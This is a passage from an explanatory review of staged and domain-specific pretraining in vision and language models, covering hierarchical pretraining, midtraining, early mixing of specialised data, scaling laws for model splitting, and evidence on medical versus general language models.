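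Farazpay and Bora suggest that pretraining left the weights in a state that fine-tuning could not easily adapt. The pretraining data may also have been ambiguous in the same way as the wings without their angles, because the equations turn the same starting state into different next states. The pool held only four related equations, but negative transfer also occurs in larger models. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five pretrained designs on eight kinds of physical system and found negative transfer in 37.5% of the combinations.

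Even for cars, a similar shape doesn't guarantee that pretraining will help. Nerrise and colleagues measured the distance between each target shape and the closest DrivAerML car. The SUVs in one dataset were much closer than the simplified bodies in AhmedML, yet fine-tuning beat training from scratch in only 5 of 15 comparisons of pressure, friction and drag on each dataset. The datasets also differed in scale, speed and simulation method, which shape distance doesn't measure.

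## Hierarchical pretraining from general to specific data in vision and language

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers in vision and language tested whether it helps to train in stages on data progressively closer to the target, which the theory and the airflow experiments don't show. Their networks were tiny by today's standards. Later work confirms that a stage on data closely matching the target often helps, but it has also found more cases in which an extra stage does harm.

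Reed, Yue and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Pretraining Improves Self-Supervised Pretraining*, named the method hierarchical pretraining and set it out in four steps:

1. Base pretraining on a large general dataset. Most users can download the result. Reed and colleagues started from a network that had already trained for 800 passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs.
2. Source pretraining on a dataset that is larger than the target dataset and resembles it more than the base data does. This step is optional.
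3. Target pretraining on the target images without their labels, usually for about 5,000 steps.
4. Supervised fine-tuning on labelled target images.

For a set of about 5,000 children's chest X-rays, for example, the source was CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays.

The pretraining steps are self-supervised, so they need no labels. The network receives randomly cropped, blurred and recoloured copies of many images and learns to match copies that came from the same original. A hospital with many scans but few recorded diagnoses could therefore use all its scans in the third step.

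The word "hierarchical" can also describe a network's layered architecture, as it does in *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Pre-training for Agricultural Disease Classification* (2026). Reed and colleagues abbreviate their method as HPT, which also stands for Heterogeneous Pre-trained Transformers, an unrelated robot model.

### Accuracy and speed on 16 image datasets

Reed and colleagues tested the method on 16 datasets, including aerial photographs, street scenes, X-rays and drawings. For each dataset, they compared three networks: the ImageNet network without further pretraining, a network trained only on the target images for up to 400,000 steps, and a network trained on ImageNet and then on the target images, without a source stage. They measured quality by freezing each network and training a linear classifier on its internal features.

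The staged network matched or beat both alternatives on 15 of the 16 datasets. Reed and colleagues describe 14 of those 15 results individually, and only eight of them show a clear gain in accuracy.

| Result of staged pretraining | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Higher accuracy | RESISC and xView (aerial), BDD and VIPER (driving), flowers, clip art, infographics, sketches |
| About the same accuracy as the unchanged ImageNet network | Three sets of everyday photographs, UC-Merced (aerial) |
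| About the same accuracy as long training on the target alone, but reached sooner | CheXpert, children's chest X-rays |
| Lower accuracy than long training on the target alone | Quickdraw |

On UC-Merced, accuracy rose from 98.2% to 99.0%, a difference of about three of the 420 test images. On the two X-ray datasets, the staged network only trained faster. It needed 5,000 steps, while training on the target alone needed 200,000 for CheXpert and 100,000 for the children's X-rays.

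The most widely quoted figure, convergence up to 80 times faster, compares 5,000 steps with 400,000. It excludes the roughly 4 million steps of the base stage, which is reasonable for someone who downloads the base network but understates the method's total compute. In a separate test, Reed and colleagues cut the base stage to 20 passes through ImageNet, so that both stages together used about as much compute as 100,000 steps on the target data. The staged network still beat the best target-only network on four of five datasets.

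Quickdraw contains simple black-and-white drawings by internet users. It was the only dataset on which training from scratch for 5,000 steps beat using the ImageNet network unchanged, which suggests that pretraining on photographs helped little with drawings. Quickdraw is also large, with about 120,000 drawings available for pretraining, and theory gives outside data the least weight when the target dataset is large and very different from the outside data. The exception may depend on the base network, though, because Quickdraw was among the four datasets on which the shorter base stage beat target-only training.

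The staged network often got worse with longer pretraining on the target data, and it began to overfit after about 5,000 steps, especially on small datasets. Reed and colleagues still recommend about 5,000 steps for every dataset, although at 256 images per step that is about 760 passes through UC-Merced and six through CheXpert.

### Freezing most of the weights

For target datasets of fewer than 10,000 images, Reed and colleagues suggest freezing everything except the batch normalisation weights during target pretraining. These weights, about 0.2% of the network's 25.6 million, multiply each internal feature by one number and add another. The network can then change how strongly it responds to a feature, such as a texture, but it is less able to learn new features or memorise a small dataset.

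With only 1% of the target images, the frozen version consistently beat pretraining on the target alone. Its advantage over updating every weight disappeared when Reed and colleagues later fine-tuned all the weights on 1,000 labelled images. The frozen version then did no better than the full one on any of the 16 datasets, probably because fine-tuning makes some of the same adjustments.

*ADEPT* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It copies the layers that matter least for general ability, then trains different groups of weights in the copies at different rates. It improved on ordinary further pretraining by up to 5.6% on target-domain tests and 5.8% on general ones, while changing only 15% of the weights.

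### What the source stage adds

To choose a source dataset, Reed and colleagues continue pretraining the base network on each candidate for about 5,000 steps. They then freeze the network, train a linear classifier on labelled target images, and keep the source that gives the highest score. Each trial takes about five hours on the graphics processor they used. The trials need target labels, and with only a few dozen the ranking could easily be wrong.

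They tried the complete sequence of pretraining on base, source and then target data for three targets. The sources were CheXpert for the children's X-rays, clip art for sketches, and RESISC for UC-Merced. After fine-tuning on 1,000 labels, the complete sequence gave the best result on all three targets.

Gains were smaller in object detection. On Pascal, a standard set of photographs, the ImageNet network scored 57.0. It scored 57.1 with an added target stage and 57.5 with both source and target stages. The target stage alone also gave 57.5 when most of the weights were frozen.

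The source stage helped less as the amount of target data grew, and its benefit also depended on the base network. When Reed and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet's labels, the clip-art stage no longer helped with sketches, and staged pretraining matched or beat the alternatives on 13 of the 16 datasets instead of 15.

### Domain and task stages for text

A year earlier, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) had tested a similar sequence for language in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They started with RoBERTa, a network trained to fill in missing words in 160 gigabytes of general text. In the domain stage, they continued this training on 2 to 8 billion words and word pieces from biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews. In the task stage, they trained it for 100 passes on the task's unlabelled text. Finally, they fine-tuned it on labelled examples.

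They also ran a control to check whether any extra text would do, replacing the matching domain with an unrelated one, such as reviews for a biomedical task. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right (100 is perfect).

| Task | Labelled examples | No extra stage | Unrelated domain | Domain stage | Task stage | Domain, then task |
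|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations | 4,169 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Sentence roles in medical abstracts | 18,040 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Reasons for citations | 1,688 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Relations in computer science text | 3,219 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Partisan news | 515 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| News topics | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
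| Helpfulness of reviews | 115,251 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

Pretraining on the unrelated domain lowered the score on five tasks, raised it on two and left one unchanged. Pretraining on the matching domain gave higher scores than this on all eight, so more training alone does not explain the benefit. The 10-point drop on partisan news is less reliable than its size suggests, because the test set had only 65 articles.

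Using both stages gave the highest score on seven of the eight tasks. But it never beat the better single stage by more than 0.5 points, which is within the variation between runs for several tasks. Most of the benefit therefore came from one well-chosen stage. Using both still avoids the risk of choosing the worse one, since the domain stage was better on three tasks and the task stage on the other five.

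Pretraining on text from one task can hurt performance on another, even when both tasks are in the same domain. Gururangan and colleagues further pretrained RoBERTa on medical abstracts from one task, then fine-tuned it on another biomedical task, finding relations between chemicals and proteins. It scored 80.4, compared with 81.9 for RoBERTa without the extra pretraining.

A small amount of closely matching text can help more than a large amount of roughly matching text. In one test, the network had only 500 labelled sentences from medical abstracts to learn the task from. Further pretraining on 47 gigabytes of biomedical papers raised its score from 79.3 to 82.5. Pretraining instead on 27 megabytes of unlabelled sentences from the same collection as the task data raised it to 83.4, and using both gave 83.8.

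### Broad fields and narrow subjects

In *M2D2*, Reid, Zhong and colleagues (2022) tested staged training across many more domains. They sorted text from Wikipedia and scientific papers into 145 narrow domains, such as machine learning, within 22 broad groups, such as computer science. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on a broad group, on a narrow domain, or on the broad group and then the narrow domain. They ran each stage until the loss on held-out text stopped falling.

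They measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A model that guesses evenly among 20 words has a perplexity of 20.

| Further training | Wikipedia, same domain | Wikipedia, other domains | Papers, same domain | Papers, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | | 29.2 | |
| Broad group | 20.7 | 23.3 | 16.5 | 25.5 |
| Narrow domain | 19.8 | 26.1 | 15.7 | 30.9 |
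| Broad, then narrow | 18.8 | 25.7 | 15.0 | 30.3 |

Training first on broad data and then on the narrow domain worked best in the target domain, but the broad stage contributed only a small part of the gain. On papers, training on the narrow domain alone lowered perplexity by 13.5, and adding a broad stage first lowered it by another 0.7. The broad data also included the narrow domain's own text, so the broad stage was partly training on the target domain.

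Training GPT-2 on one narrow field of science made it slightly worse at predicting papers from other fields. A hospital that needs a model only for its own patients might accept that loss, but the developer of a shared model might not.

A text's source often mattered more than its subject. A model trained on mathematics papers had a perplexity of 29.6 on Wikipedia's mathematics articles. Models trained on other Wikipedia subjects averaged 22.7 on the same articles, probably because they had learned Wikipedia's style.

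### Sharing small modules in a tree

Training a separate network for each of 145 domains takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient Hierarchical Domain Adaptation for Pretrained Language Models*, Chronopoulou, Peters and Dodge (2021) instead froze GPT-2 and added a tree of small trainable modules called adapters. Their first tree covered the websites of two scientific publishers and two review sites, Booking.com and Yelp. Each website had its own adapters, the two publishers shared a set, as did the two review sites, and all four shared the set at the root.

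For text from Yelp, the model uses and updates only the adapters on the path from Yelp to the root of the tree, and averages their outputs at each layer. Yelp therefore shares two sets of adapters with Booking.com but only one with a scientific publisher. This resembles partial pooling, except that each website shares the most with the websites closest to it in the tree. All levels train together, so the hierarchy determines which adapters the domains share, not the order of training.

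On the four training websites, perplexity averaged 15.2 with the tree, 15.9 with one larger adapter shared by all four, and 15.8 with a separate adapter for each. On seven new websites, it averaged 23.8 with the tree and 24.8 with the shared adapter. That advantage came entirely from TripAdvisor, which resembles Booking.com. Perplexity on TripAdvisor was 26.0 with the tree and 34.1 with the shared adapter. On the other six websites, the tree did about 0.3 worse on average.

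Chronopoulou and colleagues then built a larger tree automatically by grouping 30 websites according to how GPT-2 represents their text. On 38 new websites, following the path to the most similar group gave an average perplexity of 23.0, worse than the shared adapter's 22.3. The adapters low in the tree had trained on much less data. Following two paths lowered perplexity to 21.7 but raised the added computation from about 11% of GPT-2's to 22%, so the comparison with the shared adapter was no longer equal.

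### When an extra stage helps or hurts newer models

Developers of large language models now commonly add a stage called midtraining between general pretraining and final fine-tuning. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) treats it as a distinct part of training. Staged training has also spread to other kinds of data. *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025) describes a method that trains first on ImageNet, then on ordinary aerial and satellite images, and then on radar images. A two-stage method also exists for brain recordings.

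In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) report a controlled test that supports the finding that the intermediate data must match the target. They trained models with up to a billion weights on web text, added specialised text to the mixture partway through, and then fine-tuned the models. They trained the control models on the same amount of text, all from the web.

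For the largest model, adding code lowered the loss after fine-tuning on a coding task from 2.174 to 1.888, while adding mathematics, instructions or general knowledge changed it by at most 0.001. Adding mathematical text lowered the loss on mathematics problems from 0.942 to 0.851. On general instructions and science questions, which are closer to ordinary web text, no mixture lowered the loss by more than 0.006. Liu and colleagues kept web text in the mixture instead of switching to specialised text alone. Another alternative to separate stages is to mix in some target data from the start.

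Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, continued pretraining BERT on each of seven text collections and measured how well its features suited nine tasks. The features improved most when the text matched the task's domain. Text from another domain sometimes improved them and sometimes made them worse. Fine-tuning might have repaired some of the harm, but they did not fine-tune the models.

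They also trained BERT's design from scratch on the small collections alone. In most cases the features were about as good as those of the original BERT, which had learned from 3.3 billion words, while the film reviews contained only 18 million. The main exception was a collection of 56,000 words, which was probably too small. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Pre-training for Agricultural Disease Classification* reports a similar result for plant photographs. Pretraining on 3,000 unlabelled images from the target domain led to 90.2% accuracy, against 87.9% for pretraining on 14 million labelled ImageNet images. A general base stage isn't always necessary, so it is worth comparing staged training with pretraining on the target data alone.

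The stronger an image network already is, the less it gains from further training on target data. In *DIET-CP*, Rodas, Montesino and colleagues (2025) continued training modern networks on up to 1,000 unlabelled target images. Their method treats each image as its own class, so the network learns to recognise which image it is seeing, even after cropping or recolouring. It updates only the last two blocks of layers. The table gives F1 scores from a linear classifier on the features of DINOv3, a leading general image network.

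| Target images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical (average of nine datasets) | 74.8 | 79.2 |
| Galaxies | 57.4 | 63.0 |
| Aircraft | 61.0 | 48.6 |
| Food | 77.6 | 69.0 |

The extra stage improved performance on images unlike those in DINOv3's training data but reduced it on ordinary photographs. This is less favourable than the result of Reed and colleagues, who found little change on datasets close to ImageNet. The method may be partly responsible, because it trains the network to tell apart two photographs of the same type of aircraft, which is the opposite of what a classifier of aircraft types needs. The stage also lowered the score on one medical task, grading eye disease caused by diabetes, from 53.5 to 49.3. Rodas and colleagues point out that there is still no way to predict such harm without labels.

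Many available language models have already learned to follow instructions. Another risk is that further pretraining on raw text weakens this ability, as Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) note in *IKnow*. Starting from a version of the model from before it learned to follow instructions would avoid this, but developers do not always release one. *IKnow* instead rewrites the training task as questions and answers.

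### Predicting which intermediate dataset will help

Trying every candidate source takes time, so researchers have looked for faster tests. For text, shared vocabulary works fairly well. Reid and colleagues found correlations of 0.77 to 0.85 between vocabulary overlap and average performance across Wikipedia domains. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni found a correlation of 0.74 between the improvement and the share of the target's word sequences that also appeared in the pretraining text. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a measure based on word frequencies correlated with the improvement at 0.87 for the smallest models, but less strongly for larger ones. These studies compared very different subjects, such as code and general knowledge, so vocabulary may be less useful for choosing between two similar sources.

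An image dataset's size and subject do not reliably predict its value for pretraining. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) compared 14 source datasets on 11 medical targets and found no overall relationship between a source's size and its value. Reed and colleagues had suggested using a relatively large source, such as one with more than 30,000 images. *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (2026) found that pretraining on satellite images gave features better suited to eye scans than pretraining on natural images did.

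Several methods estimate a pretrained network's value from its features on the target data, without fine-tuning it. *Occam's model* (2025) tested three of them on networks trained on ImageNet and, in most cases, then on a narrower dataset such as flowers or aerial photographs. The two best methods averaged 0.464 for agreement with the actual results. One of them scored 0.80 when the target was cars but only 0.16 when it was textures. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) warns that most such methods assume pretraining on a large dataset like ImageNet and can become unreliable without it, which is a particular problem when choosing a specialised source. Methods that compare the source and target data directly typically need a great deal of computation, and users often lack access to the source data, according to *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025).

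The problem persists for the newest language models. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) tested midtraining for models that write software and search the web. Quick measurements on the midtrained model improved, but they did not track results after fine-tuning closely enough to be used to choose the data. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each candidate on 33 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for an early indication, and on 100 billion for their main conclusions.

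## When specialised data should enter training

The staged recipes in the previous section save the target data for the end of training. In 2026, researchers at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, argued that this is often a mistake. They proposed mixing an organisation's small private text collection into pretraining from the first step, repeating it many times, and then fine-tuning on the same collection as usual. Organisations with such collections usually download a general model and fine-tune it to avoid the cost of pretraining. The researchers call the belief that this is the cheapest route the "finetuner's fallacy".

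### Mixing from the start

The researchers trained language models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, nearly all of them from general text. In each run, 0 to 5% of the tokens came from one of three specialised collections: chemistry, mathematical proofs, or music written as symbols. Each collection had about 300 million tokens, so at 5% a model went through it about 33 times before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then continued for as long as it lowered the loss on held-out domain text, so models that had seen no domain data in pretraining could still go through the collection as many times as helped them.

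| Domain | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pretraining tokens for equal loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The larger model in the last column was pretrained only on general text and then given the same fine-tuning. The small model overtook it on proofs. Loss falls so slowly with extra training that a 2% reduction would otherwise take far more text or a bigger network. Mixing in 2% domain data also raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on mathematics questions and up to 4 on music theory, though not at every length of pretraining.

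That 3-billion-weight model poorly represents the models an organisation can download, because it trained on only 200 billion tokens. Many of the best models train on 4 to 30 trillion, even at sizes below 7 billion weights, as Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*. The experiment is good evidence that early mixing makes better use of a fixed training budget, but it doesn't show whether a hospital should pretrain its own small model or fine-tune somebody else's.

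DatologyAI estimates that the savings from running the small model offset its extra training cost after about 1 trillion tokens of use. At 2,000 tokens per request, that is 500 million requests, which a single hospital is unlikely to reach. The company has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

### Why diluted repetition overfits less

In fine-tuning, the loss on held-out domain text began to rise after about five passes through the domain data, but in pretraining the same data could be repeated dozens of times. A model pretrained with 33 passes through the data even overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model that had not been trained on it before.

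The likely reason is that early domain data is mixed with general text, which makes up 49 of every 50 tokens when the domain share is 2%. A weight change that only helps reproduce one piece of music lowers the loss on that piece, but if it makes general text harder to predict, training on the general text reverses it. A change that captures how musical notation works lowers the loss on every piece, so it is more likely to last. Fine-tuning on music alone includes no general text to reverse the first kind of change. Consistent with this, among models with the same loss on training music, those given domain data early had a lower loss on held-back music.

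If dilution is what matters, mixing general text into fine-tuning should help too. DatologyAI tried mixing in 10% and 20% general text, which slowed the overfitting. But a model that saw no domain data until fine-tuning, and was fine-tuned with 10% general text, still did worse than a model that saw domain data early and was fine-tuned without general text. The researchers don't know why the two kinds of mixing differ so much.

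Early mixing also reduced forgetting. The models had about the same loss on general text at the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning then raised it less in those that already knew the domain. Liu and colleagues derive a limit that suggests why:

rise in general loss ≤ conflict + L × learning rate × (target loss before fine-tuning − lowest possible target loss)

The conflict term adds up how much each step towards a lower target loss raises the general loss, and it is negative when the two losses fall together. L measures how abruptly the slope of the general loss can change. Training on domain data earlier lowers the target loss before fine-tuning, which makes the bracketed expression smaller. Since the formula gives only an upper limit on forgetting, it shows how forgetting could shrink but doesn't prove that it must.

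### When a later start is better

Mixing in a very small specialised collection from the start can hurt when pretraining is long. DatologyAI cut the music data to 30 million and 3 million tokens. At both sizes, early mixing still helped with 40 billion tokens of pretraining, but with 120 billion or more it helped less and sometimes hurt. Long pretraining repeats a small collection many times. Even a 0.1% share of 200 billion tokens amounts to 67 passes through 3 million tokens.

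For the 30-million-token collection, it was better to pretrain on general text for 180 billion tokens and add 1% music only for the last 20 billion. That schedule repeats the collection about seven times. A 0.1% share from the beginning also repeats it about seven times, so the number of repetitions can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a network loses much of what it learns from a few widely spaced passes. For the 3-million-token collection, the late start again meant 67 passes, and the model still overfitted.

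Mixing in domain data early also helps more when the general text contains little text like it. In a translation experiment, the general text was English and Japanese, and the domain data was sentences paired with their translations. Cutting the Japanese share of the general text from 10% to 0.1% raised the benefit of early mixing from about 2% to 5%.

Liu and colleagues provide independent evidence on timing from experiments with code, which is plentiful enough to train on without repeating any of it. They trained networks of 70 and 160 million weights on 128 billion tokens, varying when they introduced code and its share from 10% to 80%. When they introduced code early, an 80% share gave the lowest loss on code, but when they introduced it only after 105 billion tokens, 80% did clearly worse than 10%. A developer who starts late therefore can't catch up by raising the share. Liu and colleagues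 suggest that a network becomes less able to adapt as pretraining goes on.

They also compared training on 20% code from an early point with switching entirely to code after 83 billion tokens. After fine-tuning on Python, the larger network had a loss of 2.134 with the early mixture, 2.219 with the late switch and 2.314 with no code at all. The late switch used about twice as much code (45 billion tokens against 23 billion), so quantity doesn't explain its worse result. But the starting point and the share of code both changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

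### Predicting the best share

The best share of domain data depends on how long pretraining lasts. For music, 10% gave the lowest loss in runs under about 30 billion tokens, 5% was better in longer runs, and 2% was better beyond about 240 billion. An ordinary scaling law describes loss as a quantity that keeps falling as training tokens increase, so it can't represent a loss that turns upwards. DatologyAI adds a term that grows:

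domain test loss = C + A × T^(−p) + G × T^q

Here T is the number of pretraining tokens. The loss on the domain's training text, C + A × T^(−p), keeps falling, while the gap between held-out and training loss, G × T^q, keeps growing as passages repeat. Their sum is the test loss, which is lowest where the two slopes cancel, at T^(p+q) = pA/(qG). A is the same for every mixture, but C, G, p and q depend on the share of domain data. A larger share raises both p and q, so the network learns the domain faster but also overfits faster.

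Fine-tuning lowers the loss further, and this reduction follows its own power law in T. Combining this reduction with the pretraining part gives a forecast of the final loss. When fitted to runs with up to 5% music, the formula correctly predicted that a 10% mixture would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. When fitted to runs of up to 120 billion tokens, it predicted that 2% music would overtake 5% at around 280 billion, which agrees with the longer runs. However, the pretraining part alone has 12 fitted constants, and both forecasts concern music. Another domain would need its own pilot runs.

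### One shared model, then sixteen copies

An organisation with several domains has to decide how long to train one shared model before training a separate copy for each domain. Seto and colleagues at Apple sorted web text into 16 clusters by subject and trained a single model on all of it. They made 16 copies of that model and continued training each on a different cluster. For a new text, a router compares the opening passage with the centre of each cluster and picks the copy trained on the nearest one.

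If the shared stage uses D tokens and each copy then gets D′, the total is D + 16D′. A shared token can improve all 16 copies, while a token spent on one copy improves only that one. Splitting therefore starts to pay when training on its own cluster lowers a copy's loss 16 times as fast as more shared training would. To find that point without training hundreds of full-sized models, Seto and colleagues fit this law:

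loss = E + extra + A/(D′^a + c × D^b) + B/N^k

N is the number of weights, and E is the loss that no amount of training removes. In the third term, shared tokens substitute for a cluster's own tokens at a rate set by c and b. The "extra" term is the loss that remains because one network of limited size can't fit every subject at once. It shrinks with a larger network or more training on the cluster. The law was fitted on models of up to 1.3 billion weights and predicted the loss of models with 2.7 billion to within 0.012 on average.

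As the budget grows, the best shared stage gets longer but takes a smaller fraction of the total. Under the law, a 1.3-billion-weight model with a budget of 720 billion tokens should spend 340 billion on the shared stage, leaving about 24 billion for each copy. The copies had 9.3% lower perplexity on five specialised collections than a single model trained with the same budget. On eight sets of general questions, splitting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. With the same training compute, copies with 2.7 billion weights scored 0.6 points higher than a single model with 6.7 billion.

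Each answer uses only one copy, which keeps the computation needed to run the model low, but storing all sixteen takes about 43 billion weights. Limiting each task to two copies lowered accuracy by around one point, and keeping only two copies to serve every task lowered it by up to three. Skipping the shared stage did much worse than ordinary pretraining at 1.3 billion weights.

Seto and colleagues tested splitting in a smaller experiment, training a tiny network to memorise two invented phone books of 80,000 entries each. With a tight budget and little or no overlap between the books, accuracy peaked when 20% to 40% of training was shared, because a single network could not hold both. When the books were identical, sharing all of the training worked best.

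This method trains on text from every cluster from the start and narrows later, which fits DatologyAI's advice on early mixing. But each cluster contains billions of tokens of web text, so the law doesn't cover cases where training has to repeat a small private collection.

### General text chosen to resemble the target

Some organisations have too little text even for repetition. Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered-Importance Sampling*, use a small specialist sample only as a guide to which general text a model should train on:

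1. Divide a large web collection into about 260,000 clusters of similar passages.
2. Count the share of the specialist sample that falls into each cluster.
3. Pretrain on web passages, drawing from the clusters in those same shares.

If a cluster holds 0.1% of the web text but 4% of the specialist sample, the model trains on that cluster 40 times as often as it otherwise would. The specialist sample can be small because it is used only to set these proportions, while the training passages come from the web. The method assumes that the web passages in a cluster are similar enough to the specialist ones for the model to learn the same things from them.

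The specialist samples in the main test were exam questions, with between 200,000 and 2 million tokens per task. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions for models with 1.3 billion parameters, all pretrained on 120 billion tokens.

| Web text chosen to resemble | Easier science | Harder science | Mixed school and university subjects | Mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 58.4 | 27.5 | 30.1 | 62.2 |
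| Science questions | 71.3 | 38.6 | 28.9 | 60.9 |
| Mixed subjects | 63.4 | 28.7 | 33.4 | 65.2 |
| Mathematics and programming | 42.4 | 23.4 | 26.4 | 70.1 |

Selecting text for a target improved results on that target in every case, and on science it lifted the 1.3-billion-weight model above an ordinary one with 6.7 billion. But text chosen for mathematics and programming cut accuracy on easier science questions by 16 points. Selecting for mixed subjects helped on every task, probably because that sample is varied, but it raised accuracy on the exam it targeted by only 3.3 points, on questions where guessing scores 25%.

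Timing made little difference here. A model that trained on ordinary web text for the first 90% of pretraining and on selected text for the last 10% scored 32.9 on mixed subjects, compared with 33.4 for a model trained on selected text throughout. An ordinary model fine-tuned on the exam questions themselves scored 31.0. The small effect of timing seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that a large share of code does harm late in training. The explanation may be that selected web text differs less from ordinary web text than code does.

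The method needs a very large general collection. When Grangier and colleagues reduced theirs from over 30 trillion tokens to 120 billion, the selected passages repeated 22.5 times on average and the method's advantage disappeared in long training runs. Using 16.7 million clusters also gave worse results, because the clusters' shares then reflected chance variation in the small sample.

### Training on the rooms where the model will work

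The boldest case for narrow data comes from vision. A household robot may never leave one house, so it only needs to recognise objects there. In *Multimodality as Supervision*, Singh, Garjani and colleagues (2026) pretrained networks on unlabelled images from a few test rooms by having them predict one kind of data from another, such as depth from a colour photograph. They then fine-tuned the networks on a small labelled set from other rooms and tested them in the original rooms.

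The table shows scores (100 is perfect) for marking out image regions and detecting objects in real rooms. DINOv2 and 4M-21 are general networks, and DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images.

| Pretraining | Regions | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| DINOv2 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| 4M-21 | 27.6 | 25.9 |
| Test rooms | 34.5 | 31.5 |
| 4M-21, then test rooms | 36.4 | 35.8 |

Pretraining on the test rooms beat Internet-scale pretraining, but it relied indirectly on Internet data, because the network also learned to predict the outputs of networks such as CLIP that were trained on huge web collections. A version limited to data from cameras and depth sensors did worse than DINOv2. The comparison with 4M-21 is more informative because that network learned from much the same outputs, computed on 12 million web images instead of the test rooms. The best result in both columns still came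 from the conventional order, with general data first and target data last.

Singh and colleagues then found that, in simulation, pretraining on 3,000 similar houses did not match pretraining on the test house. When they held the number of images fixed and spread them over more houses, scores in the test house fell, while scores in 100 unfamiliar houses rose. The fall reflects having fewer images of the test house, since each added house displaced some of them. Adding images from other houses without removing any of the test house improved networks that trained on colour photographs alone, but made little difference to networks that trained on many kinds of data.

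### Specialised and general language models in medicine

Whether a medical language model beats a general one can depend on how testers word the questions. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical models with the general models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each model. On tests of medical knowledge, Clinical-Camel, a medical model with 70 billion weights, beat its base model in no comparisons and lost in 36.4%. When the researchers chose the prompt to suit Clinical-Camel alone, it won 54.5% and lost none. A companion paper, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), adds that ignoring statistical uncertainty further inflates the apparent gains.

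More recent comparisons of medical models with the general models they were trained from also show mixed results. *BRIDGE* (2025) found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts on real clinical text, and attributed this partly to outdated base models and partly to training on journal articles instead of patient records. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of Llama understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), which used photographs of wounds, neither version of Google's MedGemma beat the general Gemma 3, and ChatGPT scored highest, at 72.5%.

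Specialised models compare better when their size is taken into account. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images and lost little general ability. Its smallest version cost 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that training models with 7 billion weights on German medical text raised the best family's win rate against a general model with 24 billion weights about 3.5-fold. The adapted models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

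The strongest general models are harder for specialised models to beat. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 medical questions. The 27-billion-weight version of MedGemma, a medical model, outscored two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, but most of the larger general models scored higher than it did. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) likewise found no consistent advantage for medical models over the best general ones in long medical conversations. In *MEDSYN* (2026), medical models did average higher than proprietary general models on heart and lung cases, 64.1% to 60.0%, but this was one group of cases among eight specialties, so the difference could easily be chance.

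Such rankings are weak evidence of what specialised training does. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* acknowledges this limit in its own results, because the medical and general models also differed in age, scale and design.

The same problem affects the most publicised comparison. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested general models against two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool, in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores from the published version. On licensing questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On realistic conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and both products scored just over 60%.

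A reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* thought the high benchmark scores were plausible but called the study's design fundamentally flawed. General models also won on real queries from doctors, but when experts graded the answers in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), OpenEvidence ranked first. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, points out that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' outcomes.

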